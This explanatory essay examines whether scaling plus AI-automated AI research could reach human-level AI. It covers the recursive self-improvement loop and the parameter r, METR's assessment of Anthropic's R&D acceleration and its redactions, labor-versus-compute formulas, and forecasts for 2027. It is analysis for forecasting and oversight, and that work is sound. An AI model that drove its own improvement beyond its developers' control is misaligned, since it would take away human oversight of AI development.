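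Models lack continual learning because their parameters stop changing when training ends. A person in a new job keeps improving for months, while a model starts each task with only what its training and its notes contain. Long contexts make up for some of this, but 100,000 tokens is only about 75,000 words, perhaps what an office worker reads, writes and hears in a week or two. Developers also release new models often (Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within half a year), but general retraining doesn't teach a model the habits of one particular office. This gap matters most in jobs where people learn things that nobody writes down.

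**Sample efficiency.** People learn from far fewer examples than models do, in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining. DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated 971,000 human games of StarCraft II before it began to improve by playing against itself. At ten minutes each, those games would take more than 18 years to play. This inefficiency matters less where data are plentiful, because a developer pays for the training once and can then run many copies. It remains a serious obstacle where each attempt takes a long time. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on training a model to manage month-long projects, which would yield one bit of learning per month.

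**Experience of the world.** Models have learned much less from video than from text, because text has convenient units to predict, while pixels have too little meaning on their own. This limitation matters little for mathematics and software, where models have advanced most, but it matters much more for experimental science. Reinforcement learning can use a laboratory result as a score, but experiments provide scores slowly. A computer can check many proofs in the time it takes to grow one cell culture.

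## Could a model well above the floor automate AI research?

Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments whose results are numbers, and reinforcement learning has improved models most at this kind of work. So a model might learn to do AI research while its loss is still well above the floor and it is still bad at many other jobs. Scaling would only have to get models to that point, and they could then look for cheaper training methods themselves.

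Automating AI research could make the floor easier to approach. Under the original Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss three times beyond the largest run that seems feasible by 2030 would take 500,000 times as much compute. Nobody can build that many chips, but a training method 500,000 times as efficient (about 19 doublings) could reach the same loss on the chips used for that run, provided it could also learn more from the text that exists. The halvings may not be necessary, since automated researchers could instead improve reinforcement learning or find a way for models to keep learning after training ends.

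### How the loop works

A model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and reads the result. The developer trains the next model with the changes that worked. For the same training cost, the new model is better at research or cheaper to run, so the same chips do more research each month. But the easiest improvements come first, and each later one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the amount of research done grows faster than the amount needed for each new improvement.

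Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per month. The first doubling takes six months.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | r | First four doublings (months) | Time for 19 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 2 years |
| 2 times | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 9.5 years |
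| 3 times | 0.63 | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 | Over 2,000 years |

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Forecasters often estimate it from past progress, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026):

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research inputs)

When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. When it is below 1, automated research still helps, but progress slows down.

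Real progress couldn't follow the top row for long. The largest training runs take three or four months, so by the fourth doubling the schedule would leave less time than a single run takes. Developers would have to shorten their runs or get most of the gains from post-training. The loop also has to end eventually, because no method can reduce the loss below the entropy of the text.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

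The most detailed evidence that such a loop may have begun comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

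The main public measurement, from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, is a speed-up of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, as Cotra notes, and the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement,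 another name for the loop.) METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the assessment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that Anthropic sped up than to the claim that AI was the cause, and the loop depends on the second claim.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for this risk.

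If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If the rate rose by the lower estimate of 1.4 times and AI caused half of that on the same scale, the factor is only about 1.2. Both are compatible with the public evidence.

### Why a doubling takes much more than twice the labor

If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

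rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises the labor figure to about ten times because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Each researcher would then do ten days of work per day, which is more than a company gets from hiring ten times as many people. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

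Other measures suggest smaller gains. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had a few years before, but *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from the same figure that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey on AI use published in May, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those estimates.

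Under Cotra's formula, doubling labor makes methods improve 1.4 times as fast. If methods supply half to two thirds of progress, overall progress then becomes only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up came from research compute?

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Training compute didn't grow unusually fast, but training compute and experiment compute are separate budgets. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

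software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI quadruples effective labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its experiment compute, progress becomes 4 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration after allowing for such an increase in compute.

The split between labor and chips matters for forecasting, even if AI deserves credit for both because the chips were worth buying only once it had made the researchers so productive. Chips cost money, and the factories that make them can't double their output in a month. With experiment compute fixed, a tenfold increase in labor speeds up progress by only 3.5 times under this formula. The real figure could be lower, since the formula lets labor replace compute without limit, while researchers without enough compute for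 experiments would eventually run out of work.

### Good at tests, poor at judgment

Models do best on the parts of AI research that a computer can score. In one internal test, Anthropic has each new model speed up a piece of training code. The best result was about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. At OpenAI, agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (Huxiu, 2026).

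Models have also improved at vaguer coding work. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer can at least run the resulting program and see whether it works. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time to arrive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a research direction as an example.

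In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found this divide when they updated METR's capability measurements in November. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and in its earlier results, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised; he had already described a chasm between checkable and open-ended work.

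Poor judgment need not stop the loop if testing an idea takes little compute. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 20 of a model's. The model can find as many good ideas as the researcher by testing four times as many. The extra tests use little compute if each takes ten minutes on one chip, but a great deal if each is a large training run. Weak judgment makes the shortage of experiment compute worse. Weak judgment is a more serious obstacle where no experiment gives a clear answer, as in choosing what an evaluation should measure.

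### Methods that work only at large scale

Small-scale tests can also give misleading results. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An automated researcher that tried it at the smaller scale could easily mistake the 10% gain for noise.

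Such methods also inflate estimates of r. In the past, companies discovered a method and then increased their training compute, which made the method look better than it had been at the scale where they found it. An automated research loop would run too fast for compute to grow much, so each discovery would provide only its benefit at the current scale.

Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one trained shortly before. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test would use 10²⁵ FLOP for both sets of methods. The old methods might then need only 2.5 times as much compute to match the new ones.

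On a logarithmic scale, that correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and so r, by about a quarter. If r was 2, it falls to 1.5 and the loop still accelerates, but if it was 1.2, it falls to 0.9 and the loop slows down. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds after the correction only if r was well above 1 before it, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle whether it was.

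### Are today's base models good enough?

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) says it is plausible that post-training alone could turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". The paper, by Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, responds to OpenAI's suggestion of a common limit on loss. It says this AI researcher could most likely build smarter AIs while staying within the limit.

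Under the rough definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the system than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

Larsen and colleagues present their view as a judgment and don't calculate how much post-training it would take. OpenAI's o3 makes the view credible, since it scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning requires something to score, and the tests of judgment suggest that a superhuman researcher would need skills that nobody yet knows how to score well. Developers could try rewarding a model for predicting which research projects will succeed, though each project might take months to produce a single result.

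Pachocki also expects AI to speed up research, but through pretraining. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that OpenAI "could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027, though this is far from a firm forecast. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances. Pretraining is a promising subject for automated research because loss gives every experiment a precise score, and models have already produced a rush of results in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But a score from a small run may not carry over to a large one.

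**Forecasts for 2027.** Assuming no deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of their methods extends the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line, which points to the second half of 2027. Another extends Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, which points to mid-2028. A full simulation, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

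The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the METR assessment was the biggest single influence on the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7 for AI's contribution, and a figure of 1.2 would weaken the case considerably. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive simulation put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. Either progress has been much faster than they expected or the estimate of 1.7 is too high, and a model that gave this speed-up such a low probability is a weak basis for predicting a date in February.

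Others had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz himself found METR's result unsurprising.

METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That counts against the view that a shortage of compute or judgment will soon stop the loop, but the analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed either one. METR also measured mostly tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of judgment would be hardest to see. The evidence suggests that AI has made parts of AI research much faster, but it seems nobody outside the companies can yet say whether r is above 1 once AI does all of it.

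### Would this count as scaling alone?

If a model automated AI research and this led to human-level AI, scaling in the narrow sense would not have been enough, because it keeps the training recipe fixed and automated research works by changing the recipe. Scaling could still have started the process, if more compute and data were enough to produce the first model able to improve the recipe.

The middle sense allows better pretraining recipes, whether people or models find them. The avalanche Pachocki describes would qualify if a model without reinforcement learning or long reasoning could do the research. Today's research agents depend on both, so the route companies are taking falls outside this sense too.

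If automated researchers reached human-level AI by finding better ways to do pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning, that would count as scaling alone in the wide sense. It would not count in any of the three senses if they had to invent something else, such as a way for a model to keep learning on the job, even though a scaled-up model produced the idea.
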